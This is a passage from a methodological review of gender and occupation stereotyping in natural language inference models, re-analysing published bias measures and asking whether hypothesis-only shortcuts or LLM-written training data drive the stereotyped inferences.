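Some details of the data are unclear, however. Pairs built like NLI-CoAL's should all be neutral, but Sun and colleagues report that the correct labels are split equally between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Even if only a third were neutral, GPT-5.1 recognised at most 19% of them (6.3 out of 33.3). In one of their examples, the premise says that a nanny makes a face "as she sits in front of a pizza", and the hypothesis is about a man. Contradiction is a reasonable answer because "she" gives the nanny's gender. If both types of occupation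 appeared in the same sentences, such errors would raise the number of contradictions for both and leave the difference between them unchanged, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether they did.

Sun and colleagues also built a harder benchmark in which five cues all favour entailment. One cue is a male-typed occupation followed by "he", and the others include words such as "might" and a large overlap between the sentences. Among the four models they tested both with and without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 61.1% without reasoning and 63.4% with it. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and 57.1%.

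These scores are weaker evidence about gender than the simpler comparison, because every pair contains five cues and we can't tell from the errors how much the occupation contributed. The neutral label is also debatable. In one neutral example, Alex is a constable in the premise and "he" in the hypothesis. Sun and colleagues call this neutral because constables can be women, but a reader may take "he" as just another reference to Alex and judge only the rest of the sentence.

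If newer models learn to answer neutral more often, fraction neutral will improve, but that alone won't show that they have stopped stereotyping. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked recent language models to choose between demographic groups or between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements. When the models were also given a neutral option, similar to the neutral label in NLI, they chose a group or statement less often, but the choices they still made were heavily skewed. In the same way, an NLI model could label 95% of occupation pairs neutral and follow the stereotype in all the rest.

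## Do models call an occupation itself male or female?

The occupation tests described so far concern a person's gender, such as whether "the nurse" must be "the woman". Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether NLI models treat the occupation itself as male or female. They paired a premise, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park", with hypotheses such as "This text talks about a female occupation" and "This text talks about a male occupation". If a model gave one hypothesis a higher probability of entailment than the other, they counted the difference as gender bias.

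Their published list has 38 occupations, 19 classed as female (including nurse, accountant and designer) and 19 as male (including carpenter, lawyer and baker). They collected premises of at most ten words that mention one of these occupations. They removed premises with gender words, and also those with people's names, because names affected the models' answers. Some occupations had too few premises, so they made more by swapping one occupation for another, such as replacing "carpenter" with "baker" in "A carpenter is walking towards the store".

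The researchers fine-tuned the language models BERT, RoBERTa and BART separately on SNLI and MNLI, which gave six NLI models. They tested each one on about 1,900 premises from the dataset it had trained on. They also used about 3,800 premises from ANLI and QNLI, two datasets that none of the models had trained on. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

### Is nursing "a female occupation"?

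Sharma and colleagues assume that an unbiased model would treat both hypotheses alike. That assumption is harder to defend for an occupation than for an individual person. "A female occupation" can mean one in which most workers are women, such as nursing. In the United States, 88.9% of registered nurses were women in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The raffle argument against guessing one nurse's gender doesn't apply, because the hypothesis isn't about any particular nurse.

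But the phrase can also mean an occupation that suits women, which is a stereotype. A model that prefers "female" for nurses could be using either meaning, and its answer doesn't show that it would infer that a particular nurse is a woman.

### Three measures of the difference

Sharma and colleagues discarded the probability of neutral and rescaled those of the other two labels so that they add up to 1:

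P = p(entailment) / [p(entailment) + p(contradiction)]

They calculated P for the male and the female hypothesis of each premise, and summarised the results in three ways:

- S is the percentage of premises for which the model gives both hypotheses the same answer, entailment or contradiction.
- ΔP is the average size of the difference between the two values of P, in percentage points.
- B is the percentage of premises for which P is higher for the gender that matches the stereotype.

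More bias should mean a lower S, a higher ΔP and a higher B.

| Model | S, own dataset | ΔP, own dataset | B, own dataset | S, other datasets | ΔP, other datasets | B, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 51.0 | 43.0 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 72.1 | 27.2 | 77.8 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 73.8 |
| BART, SNLI | 61.2 | 34.9 | 74.0 | 62.3 | 33.9 | 70.3 |
| BERT, MNLI | 71.9 | 24.1 | 69.8 | 64.8 | 31.0 | 68.5 |
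| RoBERTa, MNLI | 64.4 | 21.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 24.9 | 64.5 |
| BART, MNLI | 85.6 | 16.3 | 66.8 | 79.7 | 20.9 | 64.7 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that all six models are gender biased. They call ΔP the most important of the three measures and consider BERT the most biased model because it has the highest ΔP on every set of premises.

However, a model can have a high ΔP without stereotyping occupations. Suppose a model gives "a male occupation" a P of 0.9 and "a female occupation" a P of 0.1 whatever the premise, treating nurses and carpenters alike. Its ΔP is 80 and its S is 0. B is a better test of stereotyping. This model would match the stereotype for every male occupation and no female one, so its B would be 50 with equal numbers of each. Among the three models trained on SNLI, BERT has the highest ΔP but the lowest B.

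### A general preference for "male"

Sharma and colleagues also report B separately for male and female occupations. For BERT trained on SNLI, B was 98.2% for male occupations but 37.2% for female ones. The model therefore preferred "male" for about 63% of the premises about female occupations.

The last three columns of the next table are not in the paper. They come from applying the same subtraction to all six models, using premises from each model's own dataset. The effect of occupation is how much more often the model preferred "male" for male occupations than for female ones. The final column averages those two rates and would be 50 for a model with no general preference.

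| Model | B, male occupations | B, female occupations | Preferred "male" for female occupations | Effect of occupation (points) | Average preference for "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 98.2% | 37.2% | 62.8% | 35 | 80% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 83.3% | 71.3% | 28.7% | 55 | 56% |
| BART, SNLI | 89.1% | 56.3% | 43.7% | 45 | 66% |
| BERT, MNLI | 95.2% | 40.1% | 59.9% | 35 | 78% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 94.9% | 30.4% | 69.6% | 25 | 82% |
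| BART, MNLI | 90.5% | 39.2% | 60.8% | 30 | 76% |

Four of the six models preferred "male" for most premises about female occupations. All six preferred it more often for male occupations than for female ones, so the occupation also affected their predictions. RoBERTa trained on SNLI showed the largest effect of occupation and the weakest general preference for "male". Much of BERT's high ΔP probably comes from preferring "male" for nearly every occupation.

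This also suggests another explanation for the finding that bias is greater for male-dominated occupations. A general preference for "male" adds to the stereotype for a carpenter but partly cancels it for a nurse, so B would be higher for male-dominated occupations even if the stereotypes about both groups were equally strong.

Sharma and colleagues also conclude that training on SNLI produces more bias than training on MNLI. The premises from ANLI and QNLI allow a fairer comparison, because all six models were tested on the same sentences. On these premises, the effect of occupation is larger after SNLI training than after MNLI training for RoBERTa (47 points versus 24) and BART (38 versus 26), but slightly smaller for BERT (29 versus 33). The general preference for "male" is stronger after MNLI training for RoBERTa and BART, so which training set produces more bias depends on the kind of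 bias.

Two features of the test make the effect of occupation less certain. The published list has 19 male and 19 female occupations, but the overall scores fit a test set with 21 male and 18 female. A model that always preferred "male" would then have a B of 54%, though every model scored at least ten points higher. The bigger problem is with the premises. Sharma and colleagues swapped occupations only to fill gaps, so the sentences about carpenters and nurses may differ in other ways, such as what the people are doing.

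Dawkins's test of a GloVe model provides separate evidence of a preference for "male". The test used premises about "a person" and kept the neutral label. Over the full test set, the average probability of entailment was 0.88 for "he" and 0.31 for "she". With nouns such as "man" and "woman", it was 0.20 and 0.04, so the preference remained but the model usually answered neutral.

In another test, Dawkins formed each hypothesis by replacing "a person" in the premise with one of 32 stereotyped occupations, so neither sentence had a gender word. "A person prepared a meal" might be followed by "A doctor prepared a meal" or "A nurse prepared a meal". The average probability of entailment was 0.34 for male-typed occupations and 0.17 for female-typed ones. When Dawkins divided the occupations at random, a difference in label probabilities this large appeared only about once in 10,000 tries. After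 a debiasing method removed gender information from the embeddings, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.39. These results are good evidence that the model treated the occupations themselves as partly male or female.

### Do the models match the labour market?

Sharma and colleagues compared ΔP for each occupation with the difference between the percentages of men and women in it. They report that the models' biases follow the real distribution. For example, the models had larger gaps for nurses and housekeepers, who are mostly women, than for designers and accountants.

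They give no correlation, though, and the comparison ignores which gender the model preferred. For nurses, the real difference is 88.9 − 11.1 = 77.8 points. A model that gave "a male occupation" a P of 0.9 and "a female occupation" a P of 0.1 for nurses would have a gap of 80 points, which nearly matches the real difference even though the model preferred the wrong gender. This matters because most of the models preferred "male" for most premises about female occupations.

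The division of occupations into male and female doesn't always match the statistics either. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for some of the occupations, using the closest official category.

| Occupation | Classed as | Women in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | male | 2.8% |
| Chief executive | male | 27.6% |
| Lawyer | male | 36.4% |
| Retail salesperson | male | 48.5% |
| Baker | male | 60.4% |
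| Designer | female | 54.0% |
| Accountant or auditor | female | 61.7% |
| Nurse | female | 88.9% |
| Secretary | female | 93.2% |

About 60% of bakers were women, but B counts "male" as the stereotyped answer. That choice may be right if people still picture bakers as men, but then B isn't measuring agreement with the labour market. A better test of that agreement would check whether a model's preference for "female" rises with the percentage of women in an occupation.

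### Forcing a choice

Sharma and colleagues discarded the neutral label, so the models had to choose between entailment and contradiction. The following invented example shows how this can affect the scores.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | P after dropping neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A male occupation | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| A female occupation | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

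The model gives neutral a probability of 90% for both hypotheses. Its probabilities of entailment differ by only 6 points, but ΔP is 60 points. On S, the model counts as changing its answer from entailment to contradiction, even though it would answer neutral both times. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often their models would have chosen neutral, so ΔP and S can't show how often the models would make a wrong inference in ordinary use.

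A forced choice can still reveal a real association. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that describe images. When researchers asked what a person of unclear gender was doing, the Qwen and InternVL models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When researchers asked the models to guess the person's gender, all four tested models called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

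The preference for "male" is not universal, however. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), researchers had 22 language models complete neutral sentences about jobs, and almost all overused "she" for female-oriented occupations.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues criticise Sharma and colleagues for measuring bias with the entailment label alone. They used all three labels in their own test and still found stereotyped inferences, though these were about people rather than occupations.

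### Other ways of asking

The main hypotheses had three versions with nearly the same meaning ("speaks of", "talks about" and "mentions"). In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tried two larger changes to see whether word overlap between the premise and hypothesis mattered. One repeated the whole premise, as in "'Accountants are coming' mentions a male profession". The other named the occupation, as in "A male profession, accountant, is spoken of". The table gives B for each wording.

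| Model | Main wording, own dataset | Premise repeated, own dataset | Occupation named, own dataset | Main wording, other datasets | Premise repeated, other datasets | Occupation named, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 70.1% | 48.8% | 48.3% | 66.9% | 55.8% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 77.8% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 73.8% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
| BART, SNLI | 74.0% | 52.5% | 49.9% | 70.3% | 57.9% | 66.6% |
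| BERT, MNLI | 69.8% | 51.3% | 50.1% | 68.5% | 55.8% | 58.5% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 65.1% | 54.2% | 52.9% | 64.5% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| BART, MNLI | 66.8% | 51.8% | 48.3% | 64.7% | 57.9% | 63.5% |

On premises from the models' own datasets, both changes lowered B to between 48% and 54%, about what a model would get if it ignored the occupation. ΔP remained between 12 and 31 points, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as significant bias. But with B near 50%, those gaps can't be evidence of occupational stereotyping. They could come from a general preference for one gender or from erratic answers, and the appendix doesn't include the separate scores for male and female occupations that would help distinguish the two.

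The new hypotheses are awkward sentences. Sharma and colleagues suspect that BERT's results reflect a spurious correlation, because the models labelled most of the pairs as entailment. This tendency could make both values of P high, but it alone wouldn't remove the stereotype from B, which depends only on which value is higher.

The effect partly returned on premises from ANLI and QNLI, where B was between 56% and 71% with the new wordings. Sharma and colleagues don't explain why the source of the premises mattered so much here, when it changed B by no more than about four points with the main wording. One set of these figures is also probably a copying error, because the SNLI and MNLI versions of each model have exactly the same B when the premise is repeated, although their other scores differ.

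The results of Dev and colleagues' test also depend on its wording. When Seshadri and colleagues reworded it, the gender gap in neutral answers had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the versions.

With the main wording and no neutral option, all six models linked occupations with the expected gender more often than a general preference for "male" would explain. With other wordings, that link depended on where the premises came from, so the results do not support the broader claim that all six models hold stereotypes about occupations.

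## Does the hypothesis-only shortcut cause the stereotyped inferences?

Researchers often discuss the shortcut and the stereotypes together. *HypoNLI* (2020), a study of the hypothesis-only shortcut, mentions the stereotypes in SNLI's hypotheses alongside other biases in annotated data. Dev and colleagues suspected that both stereotypes and annotation artefacts in SNLI could have contributed to their models' wrong inferences. Both came from crowd workers' habits, so the shortcut might seem to cause the stereotyping.

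The hypothesis-only shortcut alone can't produce stereotyped inferences in the occupation tests, because the occupation is in the premise. A model that uses only the hypothesis gives "The man ate a bagel" the same label whether the premise is about a nurse or a driver. It can treat "man" and "woman" differently, but the difference must be the same for every occupation, while a stereotype about occupations is a difference that changes with the occupation.

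### Two occupations and two genders

This invented table gives a model's probability of entailment for four pairs.

| Premise | "The man ate a bagel" | "The woman ate a bagel" | Man minus woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver ate a bagel | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The nurse ate a bagel | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The hypothesis effect is the average difference between "man" and "woman", which is 0.20 here. The interaction is how much the difference changes between the two occupations, 0.50 − (−0.10) = 0.60. For a model that uses only the hypothesis, the two rows are identical, so the interaction is 0 however large the hypothesis effect is.

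Dawkins and colleagues used the same arithmetic to correct StereoSet, a popular test of stereotypes in language models. In one part of StereoSet, BERT estimates the probability that one sentence plausibly follows another. After "One half of the human population is male", BERT gave "They are considered aggressive" a probability of 0.9994 and "They cry a lot" 0.9836. StereoSet counts the higher probability for "aggressive" as a stereotype. But BERT also gave "aggressive" the higher probability when "female" replaced "male", by 0.9997 to 0.9894, so the interaction is only (0.9994 − 0.9836) − (0.9997 − 0.9894), or about 0.006. In another example, BERT rated a mother far more likely to bake than to go back to school but rated the two about equally likely for a father, and the interaction was 0.969.

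The occupation can also have an effect unrelated to gender. Suppose a model's probability of entailment after "driver" is 0.50 for "man" and 0.12 for "woman", and "nurse" raises both. In log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], the first two probabilities are about 0 and −2. If "nurse" adds 4 to each, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.88. The gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.10, which could be mistaken for a link between nurses and women even though the model has no such link. Calculating the interaction in log-odds avoids this mistake. A reversal, with "man" more likely for drivers and "woman" more likely for nurses, is also reliable evidence of a link between occupation and gender, because adding the same amount to both log-odds can't change their order.

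### What do the published tests show?

Dev and colleagues' driver example is a single row of such a table. Their model inferred that the driver was a man and not a woman, but a model that always favoured "man" would have done the same. Their list of extreme errors is more informative. The GloVe model gave a probability of 0.98 that a nurse who can afford a wagon is a lady, and 0.98 that a mechanic who can afford a pig is not one. A constant response to "lady" can't explain both answers, but the objects also differ, so in principle the model could have been responding to "wagon" and "pig".

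Sharma and colleagues' results allow a stricter check. A model that ignored the premise would prefer "a male occupation" equally often for male and female occupations. On premises from the models' own datasets, all six models preferred it 25 to 55 points more often for male occupations, which the hypothesis-only shortcut can't explain. But Sharma and colleagues didn't use matching premises for different occupations, so something in the premise other than the occupation may have made the difference.

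In Anantaprayoon and colleagues' test, 87% of the stereotyped occupations were male-typed, so a model that merely favoured "man" could show a gap of up to 74 percentage points between pro- and anti-stereotypical pairs. Even allowing for this imbalance, all five English models were more likely to infer "man" from a male-typed occupation than from a female-typed one, so none of them can have been using the hypothesis alone.

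The GPT-5.1 test by Sun and colleagues suggests the same conclusion, but it didn't include matching hypotheses about women, so its results could reflect a general effect of the occupation words rather than a stereotype.

### When the premise is always "a person"

Dawkins's tests do the opposite, keeping "a person" as the subject of the premise and changing only the subject of the hypothesis. The table gives the GloVe model's average probabilities for neutral, which is the right answer, and for entailment. It also includes results for common first names.

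| Subject of the hypothesis | Pairs | Neutral, male | Neutral, female | Entailment, male | Entailment, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, she | 3,936 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Nouns such as "man" and "lady" | 11,808 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| First names | 125,952 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Stereotyped occupations | 62,976 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In every row, the model was more likely to infer the male version. Dawkins divided the list of names at random 10,000 times and never got a difference as large as the one between male and female names.

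Dawkins calls this marked attribute bias, because the model seems to treat female, but not male, as an added attribute.

These are all effects of the hypothesis, so a model that ignored the premise could have produced them. A model that compared the two sentences could also have produced them if it found "person" closer in meaning to "he" than to "she", which is nearer to Dawkins's explanation. Pairing the same hypotheses with unrelated premises could distinguish these two possibilities. If the gap between "he" and "she" remained, the hypothesis alone would be enough to cause it.

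The known label cues in SNLI don't explain the gap well. "Man" and "woman" are both on the list of words associated with contradiction, but when the premise contained "a person", the model gave contradiction an average probability of only about 0.02 for male nouns and 0.01 for female nouns.

Comparing this test with Dev and colleagues' also suggests that the premise matters. Both tests used the same verbs, objects and six gendered nouns, so their hypotheses are almost the same. Averaged over male and female nouns, Dawkins's model gave neutral a probability of 0.86 with "a person" in the premise, while Dev and colleagues' GloVe model gave it only 0.39 with an occupation there. A model that used only the hypothesis should have scored about the same on both. The two models had somewhat different networks, and Dev and colleagues' sentences began with "The" instead of "A", but these differences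 probably don't explain such a large drop.

### Where does the link between occupation and gender come from?

The most direct evidence concerns word embeddings. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that their test mixes bias from the embeddings with bias from SNLI. When they removed the direction that separates "he" from "she", the models gave more neutral answers with both GloVe and BERT. For BERT, the fraction of neutral answers rose from 0.397 to 0.526 when they removed the direction during both fine-tuning and testing. They reasoned that the bias they removed must have come from the embeddings, since the NLI data hadn't changed, and that the remaining bias could have come from either source.

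That reasoning has a gap. Removing this direction from every word weakens the link between "nurse" and "woman", but it can also make "man" and "woman" harder to tell apart, which would reduce the hypothesis effect as well. In an extreme case from Dawkins, a method called Double Hard Debias made the embeddings of "he" and "she" almost identical. The probability of entailment was then 0.82 for "he" and within 0.01 of that for "she", but both answers were wrong.

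Dawkins's occupation test is better evidence, since removing gender information from the embeddings nearly eliminated the difference between male-typed and female-typed occupations. "Doctor" and "nurse" are still different words after this change, so a model could have relearned any label cues attached to them in SNLI. The difference therefore seems to have depended on the gender information in the embeddings.

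Embeddings get this information from their training text, and BERT likewise learns from its pretraining text. But a model that stereotypes more before fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do so afterwards. Dawkins and colleagues compared 76 versions of BERT, nearly all debiased in different ways. Across these models, the correlation between stereotyping on the corrected StereoSet and fairness on occupation pairs was only 0.04. StereoSet mostly concerns other stereotypes, such as women cooking and men drinking beer, so BERT may still have learned stereotypes about nurses and mechanics during pretraining.

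*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model on two tasks other than NLI. One task was to sort biographies by occupation, with bias in the data measured as the share of each occupation's biographies that used "she" or "her". That data links gender to occupation directly. In SNLI the link would have to come from the relation between two sentences, so the result may not carry over.

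Sharma and colleagues tried to remove the link between gender and occupation from the NLI data. They swapped the gender words in training sentences that mentioned occupations ("his" for "her", for example), added the new sentences to the original data and retrained the models. The retrained models still preferred the stereotyped gender for 67% to 73% of premises from their own datasets. A model that always preferred the same gender would do so for at most about 54%. After retraining, the share of stereotyped preferences fell by 1 to 10 points for models trained on SNLI and rose by 2 to 4 points for those trained on MNLI.

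Sharma and colleagues concluded that the bias in RoBERTa and BART came from pretraining, because swapping gender words reduced it less than it did in BERT. The results support a role for pretraining in all three models, since occupation still had an effect on each after the swaps. But pretraining may not have been the only source, because swapping can miss associations that don't involve an explicit gender word.

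A model could also learn the link from SNLI's sentence pairs. If writers often treated "a man is working" as a true caption for "a construction worker is working", the model would learn to infer men from construction workers. It could learn this association between premise and hypothesis even if the word "man" favoured no label overall. Nobody appears to have counted how often such pairs occur. The model in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* that inferred two men from "a wrestler" also inferred "a family" from "a woman, man, and two children". "Family" is one of SNLI's cues for neutral, so a model relying on that word alone would have given the right answer. However, the hypothesis was also very short, which is a cue for entailment.

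The stereotyped inferences may also come from annotators' habit of swapping gender words to write false captions. A model correctly learns from these swaps that "a woman" contradicts "a man" in the same scene, and it learns from true captions that "a lady" follows from "a woman". If its embedding of "mechanic" resembles that of "man", and its embedding of "nurse" resembles that of "woman", it may apply the same rules to occupations and predict that "the lady" contradicts "the mechanic" and follows from "the nurse". This would explain both kinds of stereotyped inference even if SNLI contained no stereotyped pairs.

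It would also give the shortcut and the stereotyping a common cause. Each swap adds "man" or "woman" to a false caption, which makes the word a cue for the label and also trains the model to contrast the two genders. The two effects could then appear together without one causing the other.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues' Chinese models offer slight support for this explanation. They saw few gender words in training and showed little sign of stereotyping, but they may not have learned the task well enough for a fair test. A better test would be to remove the gender swaps from SNLI and retrain an English model. If the explanation is right, the retrained model should predict contradiction less often for pairs like the mechanic and the lady.

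### How the shortcut could still make stereotyping worse

The argument from the two-by-two table shows that the shortcut can't create the link between occupation and gender, but it could still affect how often that link changes a model's answer. Suppose a model slightly associates nurses with women and drivers with men, but normally answers neutral. Suppose also that a cue in the hypothesis makes neutral about seven times less likely relative to the other two labels, as in the invented probabilities for "The woman ate a bagel".

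| Premise | Cue in the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | No | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Driver | No | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Nurse | Yes | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Driver | Yes | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The model answers neutral for both pairs without the cue, but with it infers that the nurse is a woman and the driver isn't. The cue is the same in both pairs and has nothing to do with gender, and the ratio of entailment to contradiction doesn't change for either occupation. The cue only removes the neutral answers that hid the association.

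Length could work somewhat like this in SNLI. "The woman ate a bagel" has five words, and about half of SNLI's hypotheses with five words or fewer are entailments. Unlike the invented cue, short length favours entailment over contradiction, so it would make some stereotyped answers more likely and others less likely. Removing the shortcut might therefore raise the fraction of neutral answers even if the model kept all its associations between gender and occupation.

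### What can a hypothesis-only score establish?

Whether the shortcut contributes to the stereotyped inferences depends on how much models given the full input use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) restates the usual caution that a model's success with only part of the input shows that a cue exists, but not that models given the full input use it.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing premises to change the correct label. One premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. The edited premise described the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which entailed the same hypothesis. They made 50 edits for each possible change of label.

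| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy on the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy on the edited pairs is 73%, compared with 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set, so it usually followed the new premise. The low figure for changes from neutral to entailment is an exception to the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Some errors may come from label cues, but the edited pairs could also be harder or more debatable.

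*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* reports less reassuring results for MNLI. The researchers took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one. The right answer should then be neutral, as it was in all 50 MNLI pairs they checked by hand. Across 12 fine-tuned models, the share of answers that changed ranged from 47% to 82%. GPT-3 changed 93% of its answers with no examples in its prompt, but only 62% with nine.

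An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the premise. MNLI's writers assumed that both sentences described the same situation, so a model may have learned to answer contradiction when the sentences seem to describe different ones. If the original answer was also contradiction, it will stay the same even though the model used the premise. The researchers had to leave out SNLI because the same-situation assumption often made neutral the wrong answer. In a sample of 50 random SNLI pairs, neutral was right for only 70%.

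Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a low hypothesis-only score can also be misleading. They made an artificial version of SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the combination determined the label.

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
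|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so one code word alone doesn't determine the label. But a model given both code words can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

A dataset could hide a stereotype in the same way. Suppose "the nurse" entails "the woman" and contradicts "the man", while "the driver" entails "the man" and contradicts "the woman". If the four pairs are equally common, each hypothesis is entailed half the time and contradicted half the time. A hypothesis-only model would be right at most half the time on these pairs, but a full model could learn the stereotype perfectly. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) repeats Feng and colleagues' general warning that a score near chance doesn't guarantee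 that the data is free of cues.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only BERT model raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a net gain equal to about 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one example, the noun "camera" helped the model correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, probably because children in captions about cameras are often smiling.

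They are too strict in treating the extra noun as useless to a human reader and therefore counting the whole gain as an artefact. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and the full premise says that the boy is playing with a toy train. The noun is a genuine, if incomplete, clue. The experiment does show that a single word from the premise can combine with the hypothesis to change a model's answer, and an occupation is also a single word.

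### The experiment that would decide the matter

To test directly whether the shortcut causes the stereotyped inferences, researchers could remove it from the training data, retrain the same model and repeat the occupation tests. They would need four versions of the data to find out what else contributes.

| Training data | Label cues in the hypotheses | Links between gender and occupation |
|---|---|---|
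| Original SNLI | Kept | Kept |
| New premises | Removed | Kept |
| Gender balanced | Mostly kept | Removed |
| Both changes | Removed | Removed |

Writers could remove the cues by creating new premises so that every hypothesis appears once with each label. No hypothesis-only model could then beat chance. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly ask whether editing training pairs to reverse their labels would weaken the cues. Researchers would also have to keep the original associations between gender and occupation under each label, because the writers could otherwise add or remove stereotypes by accident.

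Adding a copy of each pair with the gender words swapped in both sentences would balance gender, and the original label would normally still be correct. "Man" and "woman" would then be equally common under each label, so they would not differ as label cues, but other cues such as "nobody" and "sleeping" would remain.

All four datasets should be the same size, and the researchers should train several copies of the model on each. The test should pair every occupation with both "man" and "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The results should include the hypothesis effect and the interaction in log-odds, as well as the labels.

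If removing the cues changed neither the interaction nor the stereotyped labels, the shortcut would not be contributing. If the interaction stayed the same but the model gave more neutral answers, the shortcut would have been making an existing association more visible. If the interaction shrank, training on the cues would have somehow strengthened the association itself. The argument from the two-by-two table doesn't rule this out for a model that uses both sentences.

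No published study appears to have run this experiment. Sharma and colleagues' retraining comes closest, but it changed the gender words and left most label cues in place. Results for WANLI, an NLI dataset written largely by a language model, hint at the effect of weakening the label cues. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness*, the best hypothesis-only models beat the majority baseline by only 7 points on WANLI, compared with 26 on MNLI. Yet the WANLI-trained model that Selvam and colleagues tested labelled about as few occupation pairs neutral as their SNLI-trained RoBERTa-base model. Weaker label cues were evidently not enough to make the model answer neutral. However, the two models differ in size, and the neutral score doesn't separate stereotypes from other errors.

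## Do datasets written by language models avoid the problem?

Researchers often have language models write training data because models are cheaper and faster than crowd workers. To find out whether models also avoid the crowd workers' writing habits, Proebsting and Poliak gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, including the example about two dogs. Each model wrote a true, a possibly true and a false caption for each of about 44,500 SNLI captions, which made 133,629 training pairs per model.

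The researchers then judged 300 pairs from each source by hand. The table shows how often they agreed with the intended label.

| Writer | All pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 70% | 91% | 90% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 62% | 90% | 79% |

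The researchers dropped Google's PaLM 2 because they agreed with fewer than 80% of its labels. The other three models weren't simply copying SNLI. When a model and a worker wrote hypotheses for the same caption and label, only about a fifth of the different words in the two sentences appeared in both.

### More predictable than the crowd workers

BERT guessed 72% of SNLI's labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 86% to 96% of the labels in the data written by language models. An earlier and shorter version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), also gives the accuracy of each classifier on the other writers' hypotheses.

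| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

For all three models, the classifier guessed the intended label about as often as the researchers agreed with it after reading both sentences. With GPT-4, the classifier guessed the label 96% of the time and the researchers agreed with it 94% of the time. Some of the labels were wrong, so the classifier must partly have been recognising how a model writes when asked for a true, possible or false caption, whether or not the caption fits the label.

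The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), while the one trained on GPT-4's data scored only 65% on SNLI. This suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contain some of the same cues as the workers' but much more consistently. SNLI's many weak cues include the few that are common in GPT-4's hypotheses, so a classifier trained on SNLI can use them there, but one trained on GPT-4's data misses most of the cues in SNLI.

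The word counts support this. "Swimming" appears in 16,281 of GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them contradictions, so about a third of GPT-4's contradictions contain the word. "Sleeping", the most common give-away word for contradiction in SNLI, appears in only about 3% of the contradictions written by workers. With just ten words, Naive Bayes exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

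### Which of GPT-4's give-away words involve gender?

Several of GPT-4's most common give-away words leave out a person's gender, and two others suggest one.

| Word in GPT-4's hypotheses | Label it points to | Uses | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | entailment | 11,764 | 85% |
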